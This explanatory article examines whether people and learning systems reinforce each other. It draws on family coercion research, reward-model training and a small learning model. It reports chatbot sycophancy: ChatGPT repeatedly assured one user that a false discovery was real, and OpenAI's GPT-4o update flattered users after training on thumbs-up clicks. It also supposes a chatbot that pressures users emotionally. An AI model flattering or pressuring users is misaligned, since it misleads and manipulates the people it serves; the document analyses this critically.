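# Mutual reinforcement between a learning agent and the people who reward it

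## Two learners that reward each other

Mutual reinforcement is a process in which each of two parties rewards the other's behaviour, so that both change. Psychologists have studied it for decades in families and classrooms. For example, a parent trains a child, and the child, usually without meaning to, trains the parent. Something similar may happen between people and artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Many of these systems learn from human reactions such as ratings and clicks, and those people learn in turn from how the system treats them. If a chatbot wins approval by flattering its users, and the flattery brings them back, each side strengthens a habit in the other. Researchers can study either half of this process on its own, but it is much harder to establish whether the two halves form an escalating cycle.

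In May 2025, Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter living near Toronto, asked OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, to explain the number pi. The conversation drifted into physics, and ChatGPT praised his remarks as revolutionary. By midnight, according to Futurism, Brooks was asking it, "Do I sound crazy, or [like] someone who is delusional?" ChatGPT answered that he was "not even remotely crazy". Reporters for The New York Times later read the transcript, and their investigation, syndicated by DT Next as *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*, found that he asked for a reality check more than 50 times in three weeks. ChatGPT reassured him each time. Brooks spent 300 hours on the conversation and came to believe in a mathematical discovery that did not exist.

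Each side of an exchange like this could learn from the other. When Brooks offered a new idea, the chatbot praised it, which might lead him to offer more. When he voiced a doubt, the chatbot reassured him. That presumably eased the doubt for a while and might send him back to the chatbot the next time he felt unsure. The user in turn supplies a favourable signal by staying, paying or clicking a thumbs-up, and Brooks bought a $20-a-month subscription in the first week. If OpenAI trained a later model on such signals, reassuring replies would become more common.

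The transcript illustrates well how two learners might reward each other, but it is poor evidence that Brooks and ChatGPT did. Brooks may have asked the same question 50 times because the answers failed to convince him. ChatGPT's replies can be explained without assuming it learned anything from Brooks, since a language model bases each reply on the conversation so far and tends to continue a story already under way. The reporters tested this by giving short stretches of the conversation to two other chatbots, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Both carried on much as ChatGPT had, though neither had taken part in the earlier weeks. When Brooks described the discovery to Gemini from scratch, it put the chance that the story was true at close to zero.

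### The terms of conditioning

Most of the vocabulary comes from the American psychologist B. F. Skinner, who studied how consequences change behaviour. Reinforcement is a consequence that makes the behaviour before it more likely to recur. For example, a cook makes a dish again after guests ask for second helpings. By this definition, praise that leaves behaviour unchanged is not reinforcement, however warmly someone gives it. *The Operant Conditioning of Human Motor Behavior* describes students in a laboratory class who tried to get people to say more plural nouns by smiling or saying "Good" after each one. Most of these students failed with every subject. The few who succeeded seemed to be those with the most prestige, which suggested that approval works on people who care about the person giving it. This was only a casual impression, but it is a reason not to assume that a chatbot's compliments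 reinforce anything in a given user.

Negative reinforcement strengthens a behaviour by ending something unpleasant. In *Beyond Freedom and Dignity*, Skinner (1971) gave the example of a person who moves out of the hot sun into the shade, feels cooler, and is more likely to seek shade the next time. People often confuse negative reinforcement with punishment, which makes a behaviour less likely, as a parking fine may do. In a passage from *Science and Human Behavior* that the B. F. Skinner Foundation reproduces, Skinner pointed out that positive and negative reinforcers are both "rewards" in the everyday sense, because both strengthen the behaviour that came before.

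Extinction is the fading of a behaviour once its reinforcement stops. The behaviour often increases temporarily before it fades. Someone who puts coins into a vending machine and gets nothing will press the button several more times, harder, and then walk away. Skinner thought extinction was probably the most effective alternative to punishment, according to another passage from the same book.

The last term, contingency, means how much more likely a consequence is after a given act than without it. As a formula:

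contingency = P(consequence | act) − P(consequence | no act)

Suppose a dog gets scraps at eight meals in ten when it begs, and at one meal in ten when it lies quietly. The contingency is the difference, 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7, and the dog will probably learn to beg. If it gets scraps equally often either way, the contingency is zero, however many scraps it gets. The textbook chapter *Operant Conditioning* makes the same distinction, noting that Ivan Pavlov gave his dogs food whether or not they salivated, while Edward Thorndike's animals got food only if they worked the latch of the box they were in.

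### How a human reaction becomes a machine's reward

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that borrows this idea. The learning system, or agent, has a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. For a chatbot, the situation is the conversation so far and the action is the next reply. After each action the agent receives a reward, which is a number and need not be something the agent enjoys. An update then adjusts the policy so that actions with high rewards become more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the same loop for ChatGPT, in which the company gives the model a prompt, rates its responses, and changes the model to make higher-rated responses more probable.

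The reward can come directly from a person watching the agent. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) describes a system called TAMER, in which a human trainer signals approval or disapproval, such as by pressing buttons, while the agent works on a task. TAMER learns to predict the trainer's signal for each action and picks the action with the highest prediction. If it predicted 0.2 and the trainer gave 1, it moves its prediction part of the way towards 1. Most reinforcement learning agents instead maximise the sum of future rewards, with distant rewards counting for less. If the reward is human approval, such an agent can get credit for an action whose only benefit is to make the trainer easier to please next week. TAMER cannot, because it considers only the approval it expects for the present action.

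Nobody can sit beside a large language model and press a button after every practice reply, so companies pay raters to compare pairs of answers. From those comparisons they train a second program, the reward model, to give each answer a score. In the usual set-up, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

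With scores of 2 and 1, the formula gives A a 73% chance of winning. The company then trains the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly, which passes on the raters' taste, including any taste for agreement. But the paid raters are generally not the people who later confide in the chatbot, so the chatbot's effect on its users does not automatically feed back into its training through the raters.

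User feedback consists of signals from the people a system serves, such as ratings, clicks, replies and time spent, that developers use to train it. In April 2025 OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as an extra reward signal for GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. Within days the company withdrew the update because the model had become too sycophantic, tending to agree with and flatter users at the expense of accuracy or good advice. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first public explanation, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

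Recommender systems, which choose the videos or posts a person sees, commonly train on clicks and time spent, neither of which requires deliberate judgement. For ChatGPT, OpenAI lists usage patterns among the measures it checks in A/B tests, in which a small group of users tries a new version before the rest. These tests do not change the model itself, but they help OpenAI decide which version to release, so human reactions can shape a chatbot's behaviour without entering its reward. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt that the April version was slightly off, but the company launched it anyway because the users in the trial seemed to like it.

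These arrangements also differ in speed. A TAMER agent can update within moments of a button press. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in roughly its first year, each reflecting many people's reactions. A user may pick up a new habit in an evening, but the model changes over months, and one user's reactions barely affect the average that changes it. Brooks and his chatbot therefore could not have completed the cycle by themselves. If mutual reinforcement occurs with systems like ChatGPT, it occurs mostly between a population of users and a succession of models.

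### What mutual reinforcement is not

Mutual reinforcement requires the machine and people to change each other's behaviour through how they respond to it. The machine must treat people differently depending on what they do, and people must do more of what gets better treatment. People's reactions must also depend on what the machine does, and training must make the machine do more of what gets better reactions. Many situations meet only half of these conditions.

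A slot machine has a one-way influence on its player. Its payouts strengthen the habit of playing, but the machine does not learn from the player's behaviour. In the reverse case, an agent learns from a trainer whose habits do not change.

Reciprocity, in which each party responds in kind, can look identical to mutual reinforcement in a transcript. For example, a rude message draws a curt reply, which draws a ruder message. Two parties who only match each other's tone will produce this sequence the first time they meet, before either has learned anything. Reinforcement would also change how they open their next conversation.

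A data feedback loop can also form without any person changing. For example, a music service might happen to put one of two equally liked songs at the top of the page, where more people play it. The service trains on those plays, rates the song as more popular, and keeps it at the top. The system's own earlier choices have greatly changed its behaviour, while the listeners' tastes have stayed the same.

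Praise can change behaviour without reinforcing it. *Classroom Influences on Aggressive and Disruptive Behaviors of Students* (Shores, Gunter and colleagues, 1993) describes a teacher who tried to praise one pupil every three minutes, whatever he was doing. On the six consecutive days when she managed it, the pupil was less disruptive than at any other time in the study. Since the praise did not depend on good behaviour, it is hard to argue that it worked by rewarding good behaviour. Perhaps the classroom had just become more pleasant. This was only one pupil over six days, but the same ambiguity will arise whenever users of a friendly chatbot change their habits.

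*Mutual Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, Kieson and colleagues, 2019), a robotics paper, gives the clearest formal statement of the two-way idea. It treats a machine and a human pupil as two reinforcement learners and defines each one's action as the other's reward. In the experiments, a robot taught 34 people to build patterns from blocks, and a computer taught 31 people to play Tetris. When a pupil made a mistake, the machine chose a form of encouragement, such as a spoken remark, a gesture or a hint. If the pupil then corrected the mistake, the machine received a reward, and it learned which encouragement suited which person. Pupils who received tailored encouragement made fewer mistakes than the comparison groups. However, the pupils rewarded the machine only because the researchers had decided that a corrected mistake would count as a reward. It is also uncertain whether the encouragement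 rewarded the pupils, since a pupil who did better after a hint may have used the information in it. The experiments tested an especially benign version of the process, because the machine was rewarded for the same outcome the pupil wanted.

### Mutual pleasing and the coercive cycle

Mutual reinforcement takes two forms. In mutual pleasing, each party gives the other something it likes. In a coercive cycle, one party does something unpleasant or emotionally loaded until the other gives in. The other gives in to get relief, and the habits of pressuring and giving in both grow stronger.

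| | Mutual pleasing | Coercive cycle |
|---|---|---|
| What the first party does | Offers something pleasant, such as praise | Presses, for example by nagging |
| What the first party gets | Something pleasant in return, such as approval | Its own way |
| What the second party does | Approves | Yields |
| What the second party gets | More praise | Relief, because the nagging stops |
| In a classroom or home | A pupil follows an instruction and the teacher praises the pupil | A parent nags until the child does a chore |
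| With a chatbot (hypothetical) | The chatbot flatters and the user clicks thumbs-up | The user complains until the chatbot drops a correct answer |

The division follows Patterson and Reid's *Reciprocity and coercion* (1970), which drew on observations of families at home and laid the ground for coercion theory. In the lopsided exchanges found in troubled families, the member who coerced tended to receive positive reinforcement, while the other kept complying because it brought relief from something unpleasant. Either side can pressure the other. For example, a chatbot would be pressuring its user if it answered a goodbye with a guilt-inducing plea.

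The two forms may differ very little for the machine, but they differ greatly for people. Many training methods will treat a reward that rises from −1 to 0 when a complaint stops the same as one that rises from 0 to 1 when praise arrives, because the improvement is the same size. Shores and colleagues expected coercive exchanges to be unpleasant for both people, making them more likely to avoid each other. A child can't easily leave a family, but a user can close a chat window, so many coercive cycles with machines may end early. Mutual pleasing doesn't give people this reason to leave. Skinner observed that people escape from or attack those who control them by unpleasant means, whereas the misuse of attention and approval often goes unnoticed. He classed flattery with bad cheques as a "counterfeit" reinforcer. If his argument is right, the pleasant form is more likely to last between a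 person and a chatbot, and less likely to draw complaints.

### Early versions of the idea

The idea that learners also train their trainers was a joke before it was a research programme. In a cartoon from the *Jester*, Columbia University's campus humour magazine, two rats stand in a conditioning chamber and one says, "Boy, do we have this guy conditioned," because the experimenter drops in a pellet every time it presses the bar. *Wit, Wisdom, and Principles of Psychology* traces the drawing to two undergraduates who had taken the university's introductory course on conditioning, which included laboratory work. The rat has a point if its pressing makes the experimenter more likely to keep supplying pellets, but if he would have supplied them anyway, the influence runs only from him to the rat.

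Developmental researchers began to take children's effect on their parents seriously in the late 1960s. Psychologists had long found that certain kinds of parents tend to have certain kinds of children, and had concluded that the parents were the cause. Bell (1968), in *A reinterpretation of the direction of effects in studies of socialization*, objected that a correlation does not show which way the effect runs, and that children's effect on parents could explain much of the evidence equally well. Bell's argument relied on traits that children are born with, so it did not show a loop. A baby who is irritable from birth can wear down a parent without either of them having reinforced the other. Skinner supplied the mechanism for a loop three years later with the example of the nagging parent in the table. The child escapes the nagging by doing the chore, which also reinforces the parent's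 habit of nagging.

In 1971 Graubard, Rosenberg and Miller taught children whom their school regarded as deviant to condition their own teacher. To get more praise and less punishment, the children responded to the teacher's positive behaviour with eye contact and other signs of interest, and they looked away from negative behaviour and ignored it. In a similar project, Halfacre trained students to reduce their teachers' undesirable behaviour and found that the students' own undesirable behaviour changed too. Because the students had been coached, it is unclear how much of their improvement came from the change in their teachers.

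Pupils can shape their teachers' behaviour without being coached to do so. Shores and colleagues cite a 1991 experiment by Carr, Taylor and Robinson in which adults gave easier tasks to children with problem behaviour than to cooperative ones. The researchers attributed this to negative reinforcement, because giving easier work let the adults avoid the problem behaviour.

The idea reached machine learning in a milder form. Knox and Stone suspected that the human trainer of a learning agent is a "moving target" who expects more for the same reward as the agent improves. Such a trainer does change in response to the agent, but in a way that makes approval harder to earn. They had not tested this conjecture when they published it.

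## How parents and children train each other into conflict

No setting offers a better chance of finding a complete coercive cycle than the family, where psychologists have looked for such cycles since the 1960s. Their main explanation is coercion theory, which Gerald Patterson and colleagues developed at the Oregon Social Learning Center. *Toward a Comprehensive Model of Antisocial Development* (Granic and Patterson, 2006) traces the theory to observations in nursery schools. When one child attacked another and the victim cried, gave up the toy or left, the attacker had won and was more likely to attack again. The researchers then collected hundreds of observations of parents and children at home to find out where such habits came from.

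### One quarrel, step by step

Suppose a mother tells her son, in an irritated voice, to stop playing video games and help clean the house. He whines and then shouts. After a few minutes she gives up and does the cleaning herself, and he goes quiet and returns to his game.

The boy and his mother have just rewarded each other. His shouting got rid of a demand he disliked, and her retreat got rid of the noise. Both behaviors were negatively reinforced, so he is more likely to shout tomorrow and she is more likely to retreat. Hyde, Trentacosta and Bezek (2025), in *Annual Research Review*, point out that parents and children pick up these habits without meaning to, and may keep them even if neither wants them.

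Their own example takes place in a supermarket. A child demands sweets, the parent refuses, the child throws a tantrum, and the embarrassed parent buys the sweets. This time the child gets something pleasant, which positively reinforces the tantrum, while the parent still gets relief. If the parent shouts at the child later, the punishment does little to weaken the habit, because the sweets came straight after the tantrum. On the next trip the parent may give in sooner, or hold out until the child makes a bigger scene.

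Parent and child are both better off a minute after the quarrel, which is why the habit is hard to break. The harm comes too long after any one quarrel to discourage it. The parent gradually loses control over the child's behaviour, and the child uses the same tactics on teachers and classmates, who may respond less kindly. Hyde and colleagues add that frequent quarrels leave less time for pleasant exchanges, so parent and child have less reason to be nice to each other.

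Parents and children also get many chances to practise. In families that had sought clinical help, Patterson's group found that a relative did something unpleasant to an aggressive child at least once every three minutes. Most of these acts were minor, such as giving a vague order in an irritated voice. But at that rate there are about 60 in three hours at home, and only a few need to go through the whole sequence for both sides to learn from them.

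Parents who yield only occasionally can make matters worse. Imagine a father who gives in to one whine in ten, three shouts in ten and eight full tantrums in ten. He refuses often enough to think of himself as firm, but because tantrums work much more often than whining, the child will probably learn to skip the whining. If the father then resolves never to give in again, the tantrums will often get worse before they fade, as behaviour tends to do during extinction. If he gives in when they are at their worst, he will have reinforced the most extreme tantrum so far. A child used to being refused many times before succeeding also has little reason to stop after one more refusal.

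The roles can switch, as in Skinner's example of the nagging parent. Hyde and colleagues think harsh discipline often works briefly and then stops working, because the child learns to ignore it or to escalate in return. According to *Coercion Theory* (Thomas, 2011), the child's aggression becomes more varied and intense with enough repetition. This part of the theory matters most for the question of escalation, and it is much harder to demonstrate than a single quarrel.

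### Do tactics follow their pay-offs?

The story of the tantrum is easy to believe, and nearly any quarrel can be made to fit it afterwards. A proper test needs a prediction about which tactics a particular child will use. Patterson's group took one from the matching law, which the psychologist Richard Herrnstein worked out with pigeons in 1961. It holds that an animal divides its behaviour among the available options in proportion to the reinforcement it gets from each. With two options:

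B₁ / (B₁ + B₂) = R₁ / (R₁ + R₂)

Here B₁ and B₂ are how often the animal performs each behavior, and R₁ and R₂ are how much reinforcement each behavior brings. A pigeon that gets 30 of its 40 food rewards from the left key should make about three quarters of its pecks on that key.

Ending a quarrel reinforces the tactic that ended it. Snyder and Patterson (1995), in *Individual differences in social aggression*, observed ten aggressive and ten nonaggressive boys with their mothers, for ten hours each. For each tactic a boy used, they calculated how likely his mother was to end the conflict in response, relative to his other tactics. In a later period, the boys tended to use the tactics that had worked best earlier, and the correlation was statistically significant. Similarly, the mothers' choice of tactics matched how their sons had reinforced them.

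Two details of the design make this more convincing. First, Snyder and Patterson used the chance that a tactic would succeed instead of its total number of successes. The total would be misleading because a boy who shouts all day will end more quarrels by shouting than by any other means, just because he shouts so much. Second, they measured these success rates before the behaviour they were trying to predict.

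The matching law predicts only how often a person uses each tactic relative to the others. Two boys may both shout in half of their quarrels, but if one boy quarrels twice a day and the other 20 times, the second is far more aggressive. Snyder and Patterson therefore also measured how much unpleasantness each person faced. This measure, combined with how well aggression worked, predicted differences in later aggression among both the boys and the mothers. The aggressive and nonaggressive pairs also differed in how much they reinforced each other's aggressive tactics.

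This study comes closer than most to showing both halves of mutual reinforcement in the same people, but it included only 20 pairs, and the researchers did not change anyone's rewards to see whether behaviour would follow. If a boy had always shouted and his mother had always given in to shouting, her earlier yielding would predict his later shouting even if he had learned nothing in between. Matching does not imply that conflict grows either, since a mother and son could match their behaviour to its rewards perfectly and quarrel as much in June as they did in January.

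The observers also did not measure relief, which is supposed to be what reinforces the parent. They recorded that a conflict had ended and inferred that the parent felt relieved. *An emotion-focused extension of coercion theory*, a 2024 article, argues more broadly that researchers have concentrated on visible hostility and largely overlooked what parents feel, although those feelings may keep the habit going.

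Granic and Patterson cite the 1995 study and two successors, from 1997 and 2002, as independent evidence that coercive cycles in childhood predict long-term clinical problems. But they admit in the same article that the measures that had predicted aggression "did not represent a cycle per se". Researchers had measured how often coercive behaviour succeeded, relative to other behaviour, and how often conflicts broke out. A family in a worsening cycle would score high on both measures, but so would a family in which the parents had always given in and nothing was getting worse.

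### Patterns that belong to the pair

Granic and Patterson treated parent and child as a unit. They borrowed the idea of an attractor from the mathematics of systems that change over time. An attractor is a state to which a system tends to return, as a ball rolls back to the bottom of a valley. A mother and son might have a playful attractor, a polite one for when the neighbours visit, and a hostile one. Each quarrel deepens the hostile valley, so the pair falls into it more easily and finds it harder to climb out.

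In one example, a mother asks her grown-up child about taking an extra piece of cake. Within moments the two are having the same old argument, and each believes the other started it. A person may behave like this with only one relative, so it would be misleading to call the habit a trait of either the parent or the child.

The revised theory also gives anger a larger role. An angry mother is quicker to see her son's refusal as selfish, which makes her angrier, and his anger builds in the same way. In 2003, Snyder and colleagues looked for this amplification in children aged five and six. When a parent met a child's anger with anger, contempt or dismissal, the child's next outburst came sooner than after a neutral or positive response. Parents' tendency to respond in these hostile ways was also related to the development of behaviour problems. But the next outburst also came sooner when a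 mother responded with sadness or anxiety, so hostility is only part of the explanation. Granic and Patterson acknowledge that the study did not specifically measure feedback.

Anger that provokes anger is reciprocity, which doesn't require reinforcement. If amplified anger explains most family conflict, it is as much an alternative to the original theory as an addition to it.

A 2002 experiment by Granic and Lamey suggests that researchers had been using one word for two processes. They asked parents and children referred to a clinic to discuss a problem for four minutes. A loud knock on the door then signalled that they had two minutes to finish on a good note. Before the knock, all the pairs behaved fairly similarly. Afterwards, if the child had only behaviour problems such as aggression, the pair tended to settle into a permissive pattern, in which the child was hostile and the parent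 stayed neutral or pleasant. If the child also had emotional problems such as anxiety, the pair tended to move towards mutual hostility.

The permissive pattern looks much more like one side pressing and the other yielding, while mutual hostility looks like each side returning the other's hostility. Earlier studies often counted both as coercion, so some of their evidence may concern a process in which nobody was yielding. The knock on the door showed how each pair behaved under pressure, but not how they had learned to behave that way.

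If a hostile pattern is an attractor, it should also take less to start a fight as the pattern becomes established. Early in a relationship it may take a serious insult, but later a sigh or a roll of the eyes may be enough, and the fight may start almost at full strength. A researcher who expects each quarrel to climb steadily from whining to shouting to hitting could therefore overlook the families who have fought this way longest. Granic and Patterson cite some preliminary support, including evidence that mothers whose negative view of a child has repeatedly made them angry tend to become angry even when the child is doing nothing very unpleasant.

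The best evidence of growth in their article comes from teenage friends, who rewarded each other with approval. Dishion and colleagues had found that delinquent boys responded warmly when a friend talked about stealing or taking drugs, while other pairs of friends did not. Granic and Dishion (2003) then videotaped conversations between best friends and timed each stretch of talk about breaking rules. In some pairs, these stretches got longer as the conversation went on. A steeper increase predicted more serious antisocial behaviour and drug abuse three years later, even after the researchers allowed for earlier behaviour, coercion at home and deviant friends in childhood. The average length of the stretches predicted neither outcome. A single conversation is a short time in which to observe a habit growing, but the result supports measuring how the stretches change as well as their average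 length.

### Why families must be compared with themselves

Observing families at home is slow and expensive, so most long-term studies rely on questionnaires. These studies have often found that children's behaviour problems predict harsher parenting a year or two later, and that harsher parenting predicts later behaviour problems. A cycle could explain this pattern, but so could lasting differences between families. Poverty might strain parents and children alike. Genes might also contribute, since most parents share genes with their children, and Hyde and colleagues report that genetic differences account for about half of the variation in antisocial behaviour among young people. A short temper could therefore run in a family without parents and children having taught it to each other.

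*Bidirectional Associations Between Externalizing Behavior Problems and Maladaptive Parenting Within Parent-Son Dyads* (Besemer, Loeber and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the problem with an example from medicine. People who exercise a lot have fewer heart attacks than people who don't, yet any one person is more likely to have a heart attack while exercising than while resting. It would be a mistake to infer either fact from the other.

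Coercion theory predicts that when a mother becomes harsher than she usually is, her son will later behave worse than he usually does, and that when he behaves worse than usual, she will later become harsher than usual. A correlation between harshness and bad behaviour across families is not enough to show this. Suppose that on a ten-point scale one mother scores 2 for harshness every year and her son scores 3 for behaviour problems, while another mother scores 8 and her son 9. Harshness and behaviour problems are perfectly correlated across the two families, but neither changes within either family, so there is no sign that mother and son affect each other.

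Researchers can test this by giving each person a usual level and studying only the departures from it:

child next time = a × child now + b × parent now + chance

parent next time = c × parent now + d × child now + chance

A two-way effect requires both b and d to be positive. If b is 0.15, then when a parent is one standard deviation harsher than usual, the child later behaves 0.15 standard deviations worse than usual. Comparing each person with their own usual level removes the influence of lasting differences such as genes, but not of events that affect both people at once, such as a divorce.

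Besemer and colleagues used a related method with 503 boys in Pittsburgh, about half of whom had scored high for early conduct problems. Every six months for four years, parents reported on physical punishment, shared activities and communication. Parents and teachers also rated the boys' behaviour. When the researchers compared each family with itself over time, they found no effect in either direction from one assessment to the next. An earlier analysis of the same project had found effects in both directions, but it compared families with one another.

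That result does not rule out coercive cycles. When a boy's conduct became worse than usual, his parent did tend to use more physical punishment in the same six-month period, but nobody could tell which came first. Six months is also much longer than a tantrum, and Besemer and colleagues suggest that the influence might work within weeks, or that it might settle down before the age of six, when their study began. Methods of this kind also give fairly imprecise estimates, so a small effect is easy to miss.

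A much larger British study, *The role of harsh parenting practices in early‐ to middle‐childhood socioemotional development* (Speyer, Hang and colleagues, 2022), found more support for mutual influence. It analysed data on 14,037 children at the ages of three, five and seven. Parents, nearly all of them mothers, reported how often they shouted at, smacked or told off the child. Between five and seven, harsh parenting predicted increases in hyperactivity and emotional problems, and each of these predicted an increase in harsh parenting, although the largest effects in the model were only about 0.19.

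Speyer and colleagues present this as support for Patterson's model, but the support is weakest for conduct problems. The questionnaire counted tantrums, fighting and disobedience as conduct problems, and coercion theory is mainly about these behaviors. Conduct problems at age three predicted harsher parenting at five, but harsh parenting did not predict later conduct problems at either interval.

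Mellado (2026), in *Reciprocal Pathways Linking Harsh Parenting and Conduct Problems in Early Childhood*, used the same British cohort, with 16,328 children, to examine whether harsh parenting leads to bad behaviour indirectly, by making it harder for a child to manage emotions. Mellado found indirect effects in both directions, 0.013 from harsh parenting to conduct problems and 0.055, about four times as large, from conduct problems to harsh parenting. Both effects are small. Mothers also supplied nearly all the information, so a stressed mother might have rated both herself and her child more severely in the same year.

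A rough calculation from Mellado's figures suggests that the influence fades as it passes from parent to child and back. Harsh parenting at age three raised emotional difficulties at five by 0.05, and emotional difficulties at five raised harsh parenting at seven by 0.22. Multiplying the two gives 0.011, so by this route only about one hundredth of an increase in harshness returns to the parent four years later. Daily quarrels could still lead to more quarrels in ways that questionnaires two years apart would miss.

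The clearest two-way result comes from *Bidirectional associations between parental negativity and child externalising problems* (Raw, Heron and colleagues, 2025), which studied a different group of 9,943 families around Bristol. Between the ages of seven and eight, a parent's negativity predicted worse behaviour (0.15) and worse behaviour predicted more negativity (0.13). These effects are large for this type of study. Between four and seven, the study found essentially no effect in either direction, perhaps because three years is too long a gap. However, the measure of negativity was poor, with three yes-or-no questions whose answers did not agree well with one another. One question asked about frequent "battles of will" with the child, so a parent who said yes was describing the child's behaviour as well as their own.

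Several other studies found an effect of children on parents but little effect of parents on children. In a twin cohort, *Comparing findings from the random‐intercept cross‐lagged panel model* reports that behaviour problems at age nine predicted worse parenting at twelve (0.11), while the reverse effect was 0.05 and could have been due to chance. Another twin study, *Less Positive Parenting Appears to be a Consequence, Rather Than a Cause* (2026), reports the same pattern for antisocial behaviour and a lack of parental warmth. *Changing Family Dynamics Through Childhood* (2025) found weak effects in both directions, but its data came from the British cohort that Speyer and Mellado had used, so it is not really an independent confirmation.

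Studies of adopted children and identical twins provide some evidence that parents affect children's behaviour, even if the effect is difficult to detect from one questionnaire to the next. Adoptive parents don't share genes with their children, which removes one of the main alternative explanations. Hyde and colleagues describe a project with more than 500 adopted children in which harsh parenting and callous behaviour each predicted the other between the ages of about two and four and a half. They also cite evidence that, in pairs of identical twins, the twin who was treated more harshly tended to have more conduct problems.

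The evidence that children influence parents is somewhat more consistent than the evidence that parents influence children. This fits Bell's 1968 argument that researchers had given parents too much of the credit and the blame, but it is weaker support for a cycle, which needs both effects in the same families. Even a solid two-way effect in a questionnaire study would not identify the mechanism, because harshness and misbehaviour might increase each other through reciprocity or exhaustion, without anyone learning that pressing works. The questionnaire studies followed families for years but did not record what each act achieved, while the home observers recorded this but did not establish that conflict was growing.

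### Five tests for a coercive cycle

Five findings together would be strong evidence of a coercive cycle, in a family or elsewhere. None of these family studies tested for all five in the same pairs.

1. **Pressing wins yielding more often than milder acts do.** A parent who gives in to polite requests as readily as to tantrums gives the child no reason to throw one. Snyder and Patterson's comparison of tactics is the right kind of evidence, because it shows how well aggression worked relative to the alternatives.

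2. **Yielding ends the pressing.** If the child goes on screaming after getting the sweets, the parent gets no relief and has no reason to yield again. Observers should check whether the screaming stops sooner after the parent gives in than after the parent refuses. The pause may be short, and the next demand may follow within the hour.

3. **Both habits grow because of these consequences.** The child must press more and the parent must yield more, and the growth should be greatest where each has paid off best. This separates a coercive cycle from reciprocity. Snyder and Patterson linked earlier pay-offs to later tactics on both sides, but they did so with correlations in 20 pairs.

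4. **Intensity rises.** Later episodes should be fiercer than earlier ones, or start from smaller provocations. Family research is thin here. In the cohort that Speyer and colleagues studied, average harsh parenting fell from 6.4 points out of 12 at age three to 5.1 at age seven. Most young children also become less aggressive as they grow up. Hyde and colleagues cite studies in which 4% to 6% of children had persistently high conduct problems, but staying high is different from getting worse. If coercive cycles do escalate, they probably do so in a minority of families, and an average would hide them.

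5. **The pattern fades when the consequences are withheld.** A parent who reliably stops yielding should see the tantrums fade, possibly after a temporary increase. This is the most informative of the tests, because someone deliberately changes the supposed cause. Patterson reports in *Etiology and treatment of child and adolescent antisocial behavior* that studies in the early 1970s reduced antisocial behaviour by training parents to alter what followed it. To pin the improvement on the end of yielding, though, researchers would have to separate that change from everything else the parents learned, such as praising good behaviour more often.

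## When two-way reinforcement grows and when it dies out

Two parties can reinforce each other without their conflict growing. In Mellado's figures, so little of an increase in a parent's harshness fed back to the parent that the loop would fade by itself, though a stronger loop might not. The outcome also depends on how fast each side learns and on the habits they start with, so showing that each side influences the other is not enough to predict whether conflict will grow.

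### Two habits in a small model

A small model helps to show why. It is an illustration and not a published result, and nobody has fitted it to data. An agent sometimes presses a person, and the person sometimes yields. Let p be the share of the agent's turns in which it presses, and q the share of those pressings to which the person yields. The two habits change at these speeds:

dp/dt = αp(1 − p)[gq − c(1 − q)]

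dq/dt = βpq(1 − q)A

The agent gains g if the person yields and loses c if the person refuses, so the square bracket is the average reward from pressing. When it is positive, the agent presses more. A is the value of yielding to the person, which is the immediate relief minus the later harm, which the person discounts because it is distant. If the relief is worth 1 and a later harm of 3 is discounted to a fifth of its size, A is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. The second equation contains p because the person learns about yielding only when the agent presses. The learning rates of the agent and the person are α and β.

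The factors p(1 − p) and q(1 − q) slow learning near 0 and 1. An agent that rarely presses has few chances to learn whether pressing works, and one that almost always presses has little room to press more. These factors come from Cross learning, a rule in which a rewarded action becomes more probable. *The Evolutionary Dynamics of Independent Learning Agents in Population Games* (2020) points out that a Cross learner stops changing once the probability of an action reaches 0 or 1. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) credits Börgers and Sarin with a 1997 theorem that Cross learning with very small steps follows the replicator equation, which describes how successful strategies spread through a population. *Experience-replay Innovative Dynamics* (2025) states the result for two learners facing each other. The form of the equations is therefore standard, but real people will follow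 them only roughly.

In one example, g and c are both 1, A is 0.4, and the two sides learn at the same rate. The square bracket is then 2q − 1, so pressing brings a net gain on average only if the person yields more than half the time. If q starts above one half, pressing grows until the agent presses at nearly every turn. If q starts below one half, the agent presses less and less because pressing loses on average, while the person yields more and more because yielding brings relief. If q rises above one half before the pressing has died out, pressing starts to bring a net gain, and both habits grow until the agent presses at nearly every turn.

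Dividing the first equation by the second and integrating gives the exact boundary. For a starting q below one half, pressing takes over if the starting p is greater than

1 − [4q(1 − q)]^(α/(βA))

The exponent here is 1/0.4 = 2.5, which gives the following results.

| Starting q | Pressing takes over if p starts above | Outcome if p starts at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.10 | Pressing dips to 0.22, then takes over |
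| 0.3 | 0.35 | Pressing dies out, with q at 0.41 |
| 0.2 | 0.67 | Pressing dies out, with q at 0.24 |

The agent is the same in all three rows and starts with the same habit. In every row, yielding brings the person relief, and successful pressing encourages the agent to press again. A researcher who tested these two effects separately would get the same results for each row, and could not tell from them in which pair pressing would grow. In the first row, pressing falls by about a quarter before it rises, so a researcher who ran a short study might conclude that the problem was going away.

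Pressing that has died out may also come back. In the last row, the person still yields to about a quarter of pressings and still finds yielding worthwhile. Many learning systems choose some actions at random to explore. If the agent occasionally presses for this reason, the person will gradually yield more often and could eventually yield to more than half of pressings. *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (2026) cites earlier work by Leonardos and Piliouras in which exploration changed which outcomes of joint learning were stable. More outcomes are possible with more learners or more actions. *Coupled Replicator Equations for the Dynamics of Learning in Multiagent Systems* shows that groups of reinforcement learners can also cycle endlessly or behave chaotically, rather than settling into growth or dying out.

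### When one side does not learn

If α is 0, the agent is frozen and keeps pressing in 30% of its turns whatever happens. The person gradually learns to yield almost every time. This may be bad for the person, but the conditioning is one-way, as with the slot machine, so the pressing does not increase. Brafman and Tennenholtz, in *On Partially Controlled Multi-Agent Systems*, studied a deliberate version of this arrangement, in which a teacher controlled by the designer steers a student that learns by reinforcement. A frozen chatbot could have a similar effect without anyone intending it.

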